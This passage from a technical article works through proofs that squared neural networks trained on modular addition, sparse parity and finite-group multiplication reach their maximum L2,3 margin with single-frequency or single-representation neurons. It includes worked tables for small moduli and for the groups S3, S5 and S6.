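The remaining problem is to choose three lists u, v and w, whose squared entries add up to at most 1 in total, so that the neuron's average class-weighted margin is as large as possible.

Adding a constant to every entry of w would raise all the logits equally and change no lead, so the best neuron spends no weight on one. This means that the entries of w sum to zero. The entries for the wrong answers then sum to −w(a + b), and the neuron's class-weighted margin on the pair (a, b) simplifies to

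p/(p − 1) · (u(a) + v(b))² · w(a + b).

Expanding the square gives terms in u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The first averages out, because for a fixed a the sum a + b takes every value once and the entries of w cancel. The second disappears in the same way. Only the cross term is left, so the average over the table is

2/(p(p − 1)) · Σ u(a) · v(b) · w(a + b), summed over all pairs.

To see which lists make this sum large, write each one as a sum of waves. This turns the product u(a)v(b)w(a + b) into a sum of terms, each combining a wave of index j from u, one of index l from v and one of index m from w. Such a term depends on the inputs through

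e^(2πi((j + m)a + (l + m)b)/p).

Summed over all a, this is zero unless j + m is a multiple of p. Summed over all b, it is zero unless l + m is. The only terms that survive have l = j and m = −j, and the average becomes

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j), summed over all nonzero j.

Different frequencies no longer interact. A wave of frequency 3 in u contributes something only if v and w contain frequency 3 as well.

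Each coefficient is a complex number with a size, such as |û(j)|, and an angle, which is the phase of the wave. Since the weights are real, the terms for j and p − j are complex conjugates, and adding them gives twice the product of the three sizes times a cosine. With one term for each frequency k from 1 to (p − 1)/2, the neuron's score is

4/((p − 1)p²) · Σ |û(k)| · |v̂(k)| · |ŵ(k)| · cos(φ_u + φ_v − φ_w),

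where the phases can differ from one frequency to the next.

Shifting a wave sideways does not change the size of its coefficient, so the phases can be chosen freely. In the best neuron, every cosine equals 1, which requires φ_u + φ_v = φ_w at each frequency the neuron uses. A mismatch of 60 degrees halves a frequency's contribution, and a mismatch of 90 degrees removes it.

By Plancherel's theorem, the squared sizes of all the Fourier coefficients add up to p times the sum of the squared weights, so if the squared weights sum to at most 1, the squared sizes sum to at most p. (The outline in the paper's main text has 1 instead of p, but the full proof correctly uses p.) The constant parts of u and v add nothing to the score, so they are zero in the best neuron. Since frequencies k and p − k describe the same wave, the squared sizes for frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2 sum to at most p/2.

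Let z be the budget that one frequency receives, so that |û|² + |v̂|² + |ŵ|² = z. Three numbers with a fixed sum of squares have the largest product when they are equal. In the best neuron, u, v and w therefore have the same amplitude, and the product |û||v̂||ŵ| is (z/3)^(3/2).

### Why one frequency beats several

The last step is to divide the budget of p/2 among the frequencies. A neuron's score depends on a product of three amplitudes, while its budget depends on their squares. Halving the budget at a frequency multiplies each amplitude by 0.71 and their product by 0.71³, or 0.35. A neuron that splits its budget evenly between two frequencies gets 0.35 of the best score from each, or 0.71 in total. An even split among F frequencies gives F^(−3/2) of the best score from each, or F · F^(−3/2) = F^(−1/2) in total.

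Uneven splits don't help either. No frequency can have a budget z above p/2, so z^(3/2) = z · √z ≤ z · √(p/2). Adding this up over all frequencies gives at most (p/2)^(3/2). The total reaches that value only if every frequency with a nonzero budget has all of p/2, so only one frequency can have any. Morwani and colleagues reach the same bound with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The best neuron therefore consists of three cosines of the same frequency, each with height √(2/(3p)). The three lists each use a third of the weight budget. The neuron's average class-weighted margin is

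√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)),

which is 0.0171 at p = 7 and 0.00046 at p = 71. The table compares it with some other neurons for p = 7, all with norm 1.

| Neuron | Average class-weighted margin | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency, equal amplitudes, matching phases | 0.0171 | 1 |
| The same, but with half the squared weight in w and a quarter each in u and v | 0.0157 | 0.92 |
| Two frequencies, equal budgets | 0.0121 | 0.71 |
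| Neuron from the centred lookup table | 0.0099 | 0.58 |
| One frequency, phases 60 degrees off | 0.0086 | 0.50 |
| One frequency, phases 90 degrees off | 0 | 0 |

The lookup neuron has matching phases and equal amplitudes, and it adds less to the margin than the best neurons only because it spreads its budget over all three frequencies. Larger moduli have more frequencies. With p = 71 there are 35, and 1/√35 is about 0.17, which is why the centred lookup table achieves 17 percent of the largest L2,3 margin at this modulus.

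The preference for one frequency comes from multiplying three lists together. In a simpler task, the network receives one number and has to return it, using neurons that contribute u(a) · w(c) without squaring. A neuron's score then depends on a product of two amplitudes, so it is quadratic, like the budget. Spreading the weights over many frequencies therefore doesn't lower the score, and a one-hot neuron with its mean removed scores as high as a cosine.

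Adding more numbers instead strengthens the preference for a single frequency. Li and colleagues extended the proof to sums of n numbers, using the nth power as the activation and a norm that adds up (n + 1)th powers instead of cubes. The score is then a product of n + 1 amplitudes, and splitting the budget evenly over F frequencies multiplies the score by F^(−(n − 1)/2). For a sum of four numbers, a neuron split evenly between two frequencies gets 35 percent of the best score. The highest-scoring neurons are again cosines of a single frequency, and the phases of the n input lists add up to the phase of the output list.

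### The same neurons early in training

The argument so far concerns the end of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same single-neuron problem by analyzing the start of training. It studies the squared network on the full table, with a squared-error loss and very small starting weights.

While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the neurons barely affect one another. Each neuron turns towards the direction where its output best matches the targets, averaged over the table. Kunin and colleagues call the quality of this match the neuron's utility. For one-hot inputs with the mean removed, the utility equals (p − 1)/p times the average class-weighted margin, so the two have the same maximizers. They find that these are cosines with height √(2/(3p)) and the same condition on the phases.

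They also conclude that gradient ascent on the utility leads to a single-frequency cosine from almost any starting point, so the search does not get stuck at an inferior neuron. For one-hot inputs, such a neuron is stable because moving 1 percent of its budget to a second frequency loses 1.5 percent of its score at the first and gains only 0.1 percent at the second. An even split between two frequencies is unstable because once one gets slightly ahead, giving it more of the budget raises the score.

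Unlike the strongest margin theorems, this account doesn't assume that training finds a global minimum. It also applies to the squared-error loss that Gromov used. But it depends on small starting weights, and Kunin and colleagues have not proved in general that their approximation matches gradient descent as those weights shrink to zero. In their simulations for modular addition, the approximation stays close to gradient descent.

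Both accounts predict single-frequency neurons, so finding them in a trained network does not show that margin maximization produced them. Measuring the margin the network reaches is a more specific test.

Neither result covers every neuron trained on its own. Memana points out that the margin theorem's minimum width excludes a network with one neuron. His counterexamples also rely on an activation that, like ReLU but unlike the square, is exactly zero over a range of inputs. In some of them, the neuron stays active on a single entry of the table instead of dying, and its weights grow without limit while remaining spread over all frequencies.

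### All frequencies score equally

The best score is the same for every nonzero frequency k. For a prime p, multiplying all the numbers by k modulo p rearranges them and preserves addition, since a + b = c implies ka + kb = kc. Rearranging a neuron's weights in this way turns a cosine of frequency 1 into one of frequency k without changing the size of the weights or the neuron's score.

A network made only of frequency-1 neurons can therefore have the same average class-weighted margin as one that uses every frequency. But its true margin is much smaller. If its neurons add up to a pure cosine at p = 71, the true margin is 0.4 percent of the class-weighted average. The theorem also requires all the wrong answers to tie, and a network built from the neurons that add most to the margin must use every frequency to achieve this.

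## Combine the neurons and prove that every frequency is needed

What remains is to find a network that contains only best neurons and gives all the wrong answers the same logit. Morwani and colleagues build one with eight neurons at each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, or 4(p − 1) neurons in total. It completes the certificate pair, so its L2,3 margin is the largest possible:

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)).

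They then prove that every network with this margin uses every frequency.

### Eight neurons for one frequency

At frequency k, the eight neurons have to add up to a multiple of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), with no other waves left over. Write A, B and C for the angles 2πka/p, 2πkb/p and 2πkc/p. The addition formulas for sines and cosines give

cos(A + B − C) = cos A cos B cos C − sin A sin B cos C + sin A cos B sin C + cos A sin B sin C.

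Each of the four products has one factor that depends on a, one that depends on b and one that depends on c. A single neuron cannot produce such a product, because (u + v)² also contains u² and v². Two neurons can, using the identity behind the lookup table:

(u + v)² · w − (u − v)² · w = 4uvw.

The second neuron of each pair has the same u as the first, with the signs of v and w reversed. The table lists the weights of all eight neurons, leaving out their common height.

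| Product | First neuron (u, v, w) | Second neuron (u, v, w) |
|---|---|---|
| cos A cos B cos C | cos A, cos B, cos C | cos A, −cos B, −cos C |
| −sin A sin B cos C | −sin A, sin B, cos C | −sin A, −sin B, −cos C |
| sin A cos B sin C | sin A, cos B, sin C | sin A, −cos B, −sin C |
| cos A sin B sin C | cos A, sin B, sin C | cos A, −sin B, −sin C |

All of these weights are shifted cosines. A sine is a cosine with a phase of −90 degrees, and reversing the sign of a wave adds 180 degrees to its phase. In the second row, for example, the phases of u, v and w are 90, −90 and 0 degrees for the first neuron, and 90, 90 and 180 degrees for its partner. Both neurons satisfy φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, and so do the other six. Since u, v and w also have the same height h, all eight are best neurons, and their outputs add up to 4h³ · cos(A + B − C).

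Gromov relied on random phases to remove the unwanted waves, so they cancel only approximately in his formula. His neurons are also best neurons, so his network has the largest average class-weighted margin for its norm. But the leftover waves raise some wrong logits above others, which makes the true margin smaller. The pairs remove these waves completely in any network wide enough to contain them.

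### Adding up the frequencies

With eight neurons of the same height at every frequency, the logits are proportional to the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over all k from 1 to (p − 1)/2. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the sum works out as follows:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
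| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

For each wrong answer, the three cosines are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90 in some order, so all six wrong answers have the same total score. In general, the correct answer scores (p − 1)/2 because every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines for k = 0 to p − 1 add up to zero because their angles are evenly spaced around the circle. Removing k = 0, whose cosine is 1, leaves −1. Since k and p − k have the same cosine, taking one term from each pair gives −1/2. The correct answer therefore scores p/2 more than every wrong one.

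(The paper has 0 instead of −1/2 for the wrong answers. The slip is harmless because the proof only needs the wrong answers to tie, and the value of γ* comes from the single-neuron calculation.)

To give the network an L2,3 norm of 1, let the cube of each neuron's norm be 1/(4(p − 1)). A best neuron of norm 1 has cosines of height √(2/(3p)), so in this network

h³ = (2/(3p))^(3/2) / (4(p − 1)).

Multiplying 4h³ by the lead of p/2 gives γ*. For p = 7, the network has 24 neurons, with cosines of height h = 0.107. The correct answer has a logit of 0.0147 and each wrong answer has a logit of −0.0024, so the margin is 0.0171, which equals the score of a single best neuron.

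This network meets every condition for a certificate. It consists of best neurons whose cubed norms add up to 1, so no network of norm 1 has a larger average class-weighted margin. The wrong answers tie on every pair, so condition C.1 holds. The lead is also the same on every pair, so no distribution over the pairs gives a smaller average lead than the uniform one. Therefore, γ* is the largest possible margin, and every network with this margin consists of best neurons.

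A wider network cannot exceed γ*, because this upper bound does not depend on the number of neurons. It can match γ* by setting the weights of its extra neurons to zero or by spreading the same computation across more neurons.

### The proof that no frequency is missing

The construction uses every frequency, but another maximum-margin network might manage with fewer. Morwani and colleagues rule this out by treating the logits as a function f(a, b, c) of three numbers and taking its Fourier transform in all three:

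f̂(j, l, m) = Σ f(a, b, c) · e^(−2πi(ja + lb + mc)/p), summed over all a, b and c.

(The paper's definition mistakenly has j in all three exponents, but the rest of the proof uses the correct formula.) For any nonzero k, we can calculate the coefficient f̂(k, k, −k) in two ways.

One way uses the logits. In a maximum-margin network, all the wrong answers to a pair have the same logit, which we can call F(a, b), and the correct answer's logit is higher by γ*. Therefore

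f(a, b, c) = F(a, b) + γ* · [c = a + b],

where the bracket is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Because F does not depend on c, it contributes only to coefficients with m = 0. The bracket selects the p² triples with c = a + b, and for each of them the exponent ka + kb − kc is a multiple of p, so each adds 1. The coefficient is therefore γ*p², which is greater than zero.

The other way is to add up the neurons' contributions. Each neuron's output splits into u(a)²w(c), v(b)²w(c) and 2u(a)v(b)w(c). The term with u² does not depend on b, so it contributes only when l = 0. Likewise, the term with v² does not depend on a, so it contributes only when j = 0. That leaves the cross term, which contributes 2û(k)v̂(k)ŵ(−k). Since each neuron's weights have only one frequency, this is zero unless that frequency is k.

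The coefficient is positive by the first calculation, but by the second it would be zero if the network had no neuron of frequency k. The network must therefore have at least one neuron of every frequency.

The same comparison shows that every frequency receives an equal share of the weight budget, which the theorem does not state. A best neuron of frequency k and norm r adds 2(p/6)^(3/2) · r³ to the coefficient. For the total to equal γ*p², the cubed norms of the neurons at frequency k must add up to 2/(p − 1), which is the same for every k. At p = 71, each of the 35 frequencies receives 1/35 of the budget. The number of neurons per frequency can still vary, because a few large neurons can contribute as much as many small ones.

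### A shorter argument

There is a shorter argument, not in the paper, that also explains why the frequencies need equal shares. Suppose first that the unwanted waves cancel, so that the logits are a sum of waves A_k · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The lead of the correct answer over the wrong answer that is off by δ is then

G(δ) = Σ A_k · (1 − cos(2πkδ/p)), summed over the frequencies.

Call this the wrong-answer gap. The margin is its smallest value over all nonzero δ.

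Each frequency adds an average of p/(p − 1) to the gap per unit of amplitude, taken over the p − 1 wrong answers. The L2,3 norm fixes the total amplitude of a network made of best neurons, whichever frequencies they use. The average gap is therefore the same for all such networks, and they differ only in how evenly they spread it over the wrong answers. The smallest gap equals the average only when G has the same value for every nonzero δ.

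A flat gap requires all the frequencies, with equal amplitudes. The function that is 0 at δ = 0 and constant everywhere else has the same Fourier amplitude at every frequency, and no other set of amplitudes produces it. The table shows how the gap changes for p = 7 when the amplitudes add up to 1.

| Frequencies | Gap at δ = ±1 | Gap at δ = ±2 | Gap at δ = ±3 | Margin as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
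| 1 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 1.90 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 2, equal amplitudes | 0.80 | 1.56 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| 1, 2 and 3, with half the amplitude at 1 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| 1, 2 and 3, equal amplitudes | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1 |

The average gap is 1.17 in every row. With frequency 1 alone, much of that average comes from a large lead over answers that are off by 3, which does not increase the margin. Adding the other frequencies reduces that lead and increases the lead over the nearest wrong answers.

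The argument also covers networks in which the unwanted waves do not cancel. For each δ, the correct answer's lead over the answer that is off by δ averages to G(δ) over all p² input pairs, because the unwanted waves average to zero. The margin is no larger than any of these averages, so it still cannot exceed the smallest value of G.

### Fewer than eight neurons per frequency

The maximum margin can be reached with fewer than the 4(p − 1) neurons that the theorem requires. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) studies the same squared network with a squared-error loss and constructs exact solutions with six neurons per frequency. One such set consists of three pairs. In the first neuron of each pair, u and v share a phase of 0, 120 or 240 degrees, and w has twice that phase. The second neuron has the signs of v and w reversed,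 as before. Each pair produces 4uvw, which contains the useful wave and three others. Each of those three cancels when the pairs are added, because its phases in the three pairs are 120 degrees apart.

These six are all best neurons, and they add up to 3h³ · cos(A + B − C). That is h³/2 per neuron, the same as in the set of eight. A network built from such sets of six therefore reaches γ* with 3(p − 1) neurons, or 210 instead of 280 at p = 71.

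No maximum-margin network can use fewer than six at any frequency. To see this, let x = φ_u + φ_v and y = φ_u − φ_v for each neuron. Up to sign, the unwanted waves have the phases x, 2x, y, x + y, x − y, 2x + y and 2x − y. Other frequencies cannot cancel them, because they produce different waves. Now form six lists with one entry per neuron:

1, e^(ix), e^(2ix), e^(iy), e^(i(x + y)), e^(i(2x + y)).

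The exponents of any two lists differ by the phase of an unwanted wave. Those waves cancel, so the lists are mutually orthogonal when each neuron is weighted by its cubed norm. Six nonzero lists can be mutually orthogonal only if each has at least six entries, so the frequency needs at least six neurons.

Tian also constructs solutions with four neurons per frequency. These solutions can fit the table exactly, because a squared-error loss does not require best neurons, but they cannot have the largest L2,3 margin. In his experiments with ordinary weight decay, about 95 percent of the solutions found by gradient descent matched his constructions with four or six neurons.

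Li and colleagues prove the theorem for sums of n numbers when the network has at least 2^(2n−2) · (p − 1) neurons, so the required width grows quickly with n. The cosine of the sum minus c expands into 2^n products, and each product takes 2^(n−1) neurons because the nth power creates more unwanted terms than the square does. For four numbers and p = 47, the required width is 2,944 neurons. Li and colleagues say their bound may not be the lowest possible.

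### Why the norm has exponent 3

We can see why the proof needs the exponent 3 by replacing it with b, so that the network's norm is the bth root of the sum of the bth powers of its neurons' L2 norms. If the network has norm 1 and its m neurons have equal norms, each neuron has norm m^(−1/b), and the cubes of these norms add up to m^(1 − 3/b). If all the neurons are best neurons, the network's average class-weighted margin is this sum times that of a single best neuron of norm 1.

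| Exponent b | 1 neuron | 24 neurons | 280 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.21 | 4.09 |

When b is below 3, as in ordinary weight decay, the certificate fails because spreading the weight lowers the average margin. Adding frequencies then makes the gap more even but also raises the norm.

With b above 3, spreading the weight raises the average margin, and the best reply uses every available neuron at the same norm. The certificate then works only for some widths, because the frequencies must have equal shares of the summed cubes, and when all neurons have the same norm, this requires the same number of neurons for each frequency. At p = 71, a width of 280 works because it gives each of the 35 frequencies eight neurons, but the width of 500 that Morwani and colleagues used in their experiments does not, since 500 is not a multiple of 35.

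Only b = 3, the degree of the network, leaves the average margin unchanged however the weight is divided.

### How far behind the lookup table is

The lookup table also has a flat gap, so a flat gap isn't enough for the maximum margin. The network must also consist of best neurons, and the table's one-hot neurons aren't best neurons.

Its margin is easy to calculate. Let the nonzero entries have size s in u and v and size t in w. The two neurons for each pair then give the correct answer a lead of 4s²t, and each neuron has a squared norm of 2s² + t². For a fixed norm, the lead is largest when s = t. With 2p² neurons and a total L2,3 norm of 1, the margin is

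2/(3√3 · p²), or about 0.385/p².

The original construction, with entries of 1 and ¼, does somewhat worse because its output weights are too small. The table compares the lookup network's best margin with γ*.

| p | Lookup table | Fourier network (γ*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0079 | 0.0171 | 2.2 |
| 71 | 0.000076 | 0.00046 | 6.0 |
| 113 | 0.000030 | 0.00023 | 7.6 |

For large p, the ratio is close to √(p/2). Subtracting the mean from every list improves the lookup table slightly, lowering the ratio from 6.0 to 5.9 at p = 71.

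However, cosine weights alone do not guarantee a larger margin. At p = 71, a network that uses only frequency 1 has a far smaller margin than even the lookup table, because its gap is so uneven.

Tian gives a different reason why training avoids memorization. He constructs a memorizing solution with p² neurons and argues that weight decay favours solutions with fewer neurons. Under the L2,3 norm, the number of neurons makes no difference by itself, and the lookup table has a smaller margin only because its neurons mix frequencies.

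### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns the maximum L2,3 margin, and its proof does not establish the result for the L2 margin. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, restate the theorem without naming the norm. The proof also assumes squared activations, which let pairs of neurons isolate the product uvw. Liu and Lu note that ReLU networks have no explicit solution of this kind.

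The margin has to be measured over the full table, because the waves cancel only in sums over all values of a and b. If training uses only some of the pairs, the Fourier network still has a margin of γ* on them, so the largest training margin is at least γ*. But another network might have a larger margin on those pairs, and it need not have cosine weights or give correct answers on the rest.

A network can reach the margin γ* only if its two inputs have separate weights. In the network that He and colleagues analyze, both inputs use the same list of weights, so u = v. They found that the phases at each frequency spread almost evenly around the circle, which cancels most of the unwanted waves. But two of those waves, cos(2πk(2a − c)/p) and cos(2πk(2b − c)/p), have no phase shift when u = v and φ_w = 2φ_u, so they add up like the useful wave. He and colleagues therefore describe the output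 as a flawed indicator function for the correct answer. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the correct answer is 2, but the outputs for 3 (5 + 5) and 1 (4 + 4) are also higher than those for the other wrong answers, by half as much as the output for 2 is. Neurons of this form therefore cannot make the wrong answers tie. Other neurons with shared weights can, but they are not best neurons, and only a network of best neurons has a margin of γ*.

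The theorem also assumes that the network has no biases. Adding them would not raise the upper bound on the margin, because they contribute nothing to the average class-weighted margin over the full table. But an output bias would break homogeneity, so the theorem of Wei and colleagues would no longer apply.

Morwani and colleagues state the theorem for primes above 2, but the proof requires only that p be odd. When p is even, the wave with frequency p/2 alternates between two values, and a neuron made from it scores √2 times as high as one at any other frequency, so if all wrong answers have equal weight, the best neurons all have this frequency. These neurons can distinguish odd answers from even ones but cannot identify the correct answer, so the certificate would need different weights for the wrong answers.

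## Apply the same proof to parities and finite groups

The proof for modular addition finds the neurons with the largest average lead, then combines them until all the wrong answers tie. Morwani and colleagues apply the same certificate method to two other tasks. The first is parity, where the proof is shorter because each input has only one wrong answer. The second is combining elements of a finite group, such as the permutations of five objects. In this task the possible features no longer score equally, and for some groups a network reaches the largest margin only by leaving some features out.

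### Sparse parity

The input is a list of n bits, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The other bits are irrelevant, but nothing in the input marks them as such. Each neuron has n input weights u and two output weights, w(1) and w(−1), one for each answer y. It raises the weighted sum of the bits to the kth power:

f(x)[y] = Σ (u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ)^k · w(y), summed over the neurons

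Such a neuron has degree k + 1, so the matching norm, L2,k+1, sums the (k + 1)th powers of the neurons' L2 norms, just as the norm for squared networks sums cubes.

With a single wrong answer, the network's lead is already a sum over neurons, so the proof can do without the class-weighted margin. Averaged over all 2^n inputs, one neuron's lead is w(1) − w(−1) times the average of

(u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ)^k · (product of the k relevant bits).

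Expanding the power gives products of k bits, with repeats. After multiplication by the relevant bits, such a product averages to zero unless every bit appears an even number of times. With only k factors available, this requires each relevant bit to appear exactly once, and there are k! orders in which it can do so. The average lead is therefore

k! · (w(1) − w(−1)) · (product of the k relevant weights in u).

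Weight on an irrelevant bit uses up part of the budget and adds nothing, so the best neuron has none. Its output weights are opposite, w(1) = −w(−1), because their common part cancels. If β is the size of w, their difference is √2 · β. What remains is a product of k + 1 numbers, the k relevant weights and β, whose squares add up to 1. The product is largest when all of them have the same size, 1/√(k + 1), and the signs make it positive. This gives the maximum margin in the theorem:

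γ* = k! · √(2(k + 1)^(−(k + 1))).

For k = 2 the margin is 0.544. There are two kinds of best neuron, apart from reversing all the signs in u, which changes nothing. One has weights of 0.577 on both relevant bits and output weights of 0.408 and −0.408. The other has weights of 0.577 and −0.577, with the output weights reversed. Their leads are:

| Relevant bits | Answer | First neuron | Second neuron | Half of each |
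|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1.09 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Different | −1 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.54 |

Each neuron has an average lead of 0.544, but a margin of zero on its own. When their outputs are halved and added together, the lead is the same on every input. In general, 2^(k−1) neurons with different patterns of signs are enough, and the theorem assumes at least this width. The number of irrelevant bits affects neither the width nor the margin.

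Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons on the parity of four relevant bits out of ten, using 30,000 steps of gradient descent and an L2,5 penalty. The normalized margin approached the predicted value of 0.607, and the neurons took the predicted form. A neuron that spread the same amount of input weight evenly over all ten bits would have only 16 percent of the best score.

The theorem of Li and colleagues for sums of n numbers contains a factorial for the same reason. The term that matters contains each of the n inputs once, and those inputs can be ordered in n! ways.

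### Representations take the place of frequencies

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p. The permutations of three objects form another, called S3, in which combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. The order matters, because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first. The network receives two elements a and b and has to predict their product ab. It is the same squared network as before, with one entry per group element in each weight list.

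The six elements of S3 correspond to the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Three are reflections, each of which swaps two corners, and the others are the identity and the rotations by 120 and 240 degrees. Writing each symmetry as a 2 × 2 matrix gives a representation of the group, which assigns a matrix R(g) to every element g so that R(a)R(b) = R(ab). S3 also has two representations by single numbers. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element, and the sign representation assigns −1 to the reflections and 1 to the rest. All three representations are irreducible, meaning they cannot be split into smaller ones, and every other representation of S3 is a combination of them.

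The character χ of a representation maps each group element to the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. It has the same value for all elements of a conjugacy class. In the symmetric group, a conjugacy class consists of all permutations with the same cycle lengths.

| Representation | Dimension | Identity | Swaps (3 elements) | Rotations (2 elements) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
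| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

In modular addition, frequency k turns a into a rotation by 2πka/p. The entries of the rotation matrix are sines and cosines of that angle, up to sign, and a cosine wave with any phase is a weighted sum of them. For other groups, weighted sums of the matrix entries of one irreducible representation replace the waves of one frequency. A representation of dimension d has d² entries, and each entry gives a list with one number per group element. Across all the irreducible representations, these lists are orthogonal and there are as many of them as group elements (1 + 1 + 4 = 6 for S3), so every list of weights is a sum of parts from different representations.

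The counterpart of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) is χ(abc⁻¹). It reaches its highest value, d, when abc⁻¹ is the identity, that is, when c = ab. For some representations it also reaches d at other values of c. For example, the sign representation gives 1 to every c with the same sign as ab.

The first half of the proof carries over. Averaging over all pairs removes every term that mixes different representations, and a neuron that divides its budget among several of them loses more from the product of three amplitudes than it gains. The best neurons therefore use one representation R each. The proof also fixes their shape. For some vectors r, s and t,

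u(a) = r · R(a)s, v(b) = s · R(b)t, w(c) = r · R(c)t,

with equal size for the three lists. The vector s, which u and v share, does the work of the phase condition φ_u + φ_v = φ_w.

### Unequal weights for the wrong answers

The second half runs into a difficulty that prime moduli do not have. If all wrong answers have the same weight, the score of a best neuron is proportional to 1/√d. The sign neurons then beat all the others, although they cannot tell two permutations of the same sign apart. (The wave of frequency p/2 causes the same trouble when the modulus is even.)

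For S3, each input has three wrong answers that differ from the correct one by a swap and two that differ by a rotation. Sign neurons give the correct answer a large margin over the swaps and none over the rotations. Morwani and colleagues shift weight towards the wrong answers that the favoured neurons separate poorly from the correct one, until all representations score the same. The resulting weights are 0.150 for each swap and 0.275 for each rotation.

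| Neuron of norm 1 | Score with equal weights | Score with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.0314 | 0.0236 |
| Triangle | 0.0222 | 0.0236 |

In general, the weight that makes the scores equal is, for each wrong answer that is off by an element of class C,

−Σ d^1.5 · χ(C) / Σ d^2.5,

where both sums run over the non-trivial irreducible representations. A negative weight would ruin the proof, because a weighted average with negative weights can exceed the highest wrong logit on one input and fall short of it on another. The theorem therefore assumes that Σ d^1.5 · χ(C) is negative for every class C other than the identity. For S3, where 2^1.5 is 2.83, the two sums are:

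- Swaps: 1 · (−1) + 2.83 · 0 = −1
- Rotations: 1 · 1 + 2.83 · (−1) = −1.83

Both are negative, so the theorem applies.

It remains to build a network in which all the wrong answers tie. Written out in matrix entries, χ(abc⁻¹) is a sum of d³ products, each with one factor from a, one from b and one from c. Two neurons produce each product, as in modular addition, which explains the theorem's minimum width of 2 Σ d³, or 18 for S3. If each representation contributes d · χ(abc⁻¹), the correct answer in S3 scores 1 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 5. Wrong answers off by a swap score −1 + 0 = −1, and those off by a rotation score 1 − 2 = −1. For any group G with |G| elements, the correct answer scores |G| − 1 and every wrong one −1. Scaled to norm 1, the network has the margin

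γ* = 2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5).

As with frequencies, a maximum-margin network must contain at least one neuron for every non-trivial representation. The sum of cubed norms for each representation is proportional to d^2.5, where d is its dimension, so higher-dimensional representations get a larger share. In S3, the two-dimensional triangle representation gets 85 percent of the total and the one-dimensional sign representation gets 15 percent.

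The theorem covers groups whose irreducible representations are all real. These include the groups of permutations of any number of objects, but not addition modulo an odd prime, which has some complex irreducible representations. The theorem on modular addition is therefore not a special case of this one.

### Networks trained on permutations

The largest experiment used S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Its non-trivial representations have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, so the theorem requires 1,190 neurons. Morwani and colleagues trained a squared network with 2,000 neurons for 75,000 steps, using batches of 1,000 pairs and an L2,3 penalty of 10^−5. They doubled the learning rate eight times, from 0.05 to 12.8, because the gradient shrinks quickly once the network fits the data.

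The normalized margin approached the predicted maximum of 0.000133. The neurons' weights were spread over several representations at the start, but by the end each neuron had concentrated on one. Representations of higher dimension had more neurons, as in the construction. Smaller runs on S3 with 30 neurons and S4 with 200 had the same outcome. All three widths are well above the theoretical minimum, so the runs do not show what happens when a network has too few neurons for every representation.

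S5 satisfies the theorem's condition only narrowly. For permutations that move all five objects in a single cycle, the sum is 1 − 16 + 14.70 = −0.30. (The published character table has the labels of the two 4-dimensional representations the wrong way round, but this does not affect the sum.)

### When the condition fails

For S6, the group of permutations of six objects, the sum for 5-cycles is positive. The non-trivial representations with non-zero characters on 5-cycles have dimensions 1, 9, 9 and 16, and their characters are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Multiplying each character by its dimension to the power 1.5 and adding gives 1 − 27 − 27 + 64 = 11. No valid weights can therefore give all the representations of S6 equal scores, so a maximum-margin network cannot use them all.

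In an appendix, Morwani and colleagues describe how to adapt the proof. They select some representations and an equal number of classes of wrong answers. They then weight the selected classes so that the selected representations tie for the highest score, and divide the budget among the selected representations so that the selected wrong answers tie for the highest score. If both are possible without negative numbers, the resulting network has the largest margin. Each neuron still uses one representation, but some representations are missing from the network.

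They give no worked example, but one can be computed from the character table of S6. If 84 percent of the weight is on wrong answers that are off by two separate swaps, and the rest is divided equally between those off by one 3-cycle and those off by two, then the four representations of dimension 5 and the two of dimension 10 tie for the best score. The two of dimension 9 reach 83 percent of that score, and the one of dimension 16 reaches 70 percent. The sign representation scores zero because all of these wrong answers have the correct sign. A network can reach the maximum margin using only two suitable representations of dimension 5 and one of dimension 10, with about a third of the budget on the last. The other seven non-trivial representations can be absent, and the four that score below the best must be.

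For these groups, margin maximization predicts which features a network leaves out. It cannot do this for addition modulo a prime, because the maximum margin requires every frequency. The largest group in the published runs is S5, so no run tests the prediction.

### Representations or cosets

The theorem for groups was meant to explain a finding from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which reverse-engineered networks trained on various groups. The paper concluded that the networks convert a and b to the matrices R(a) and R(b), multiply these, and score each candidate c by χ(abc⁻¹). Each network seemed to use an arbitrary set of representations and to learn them in an arbitrary order.

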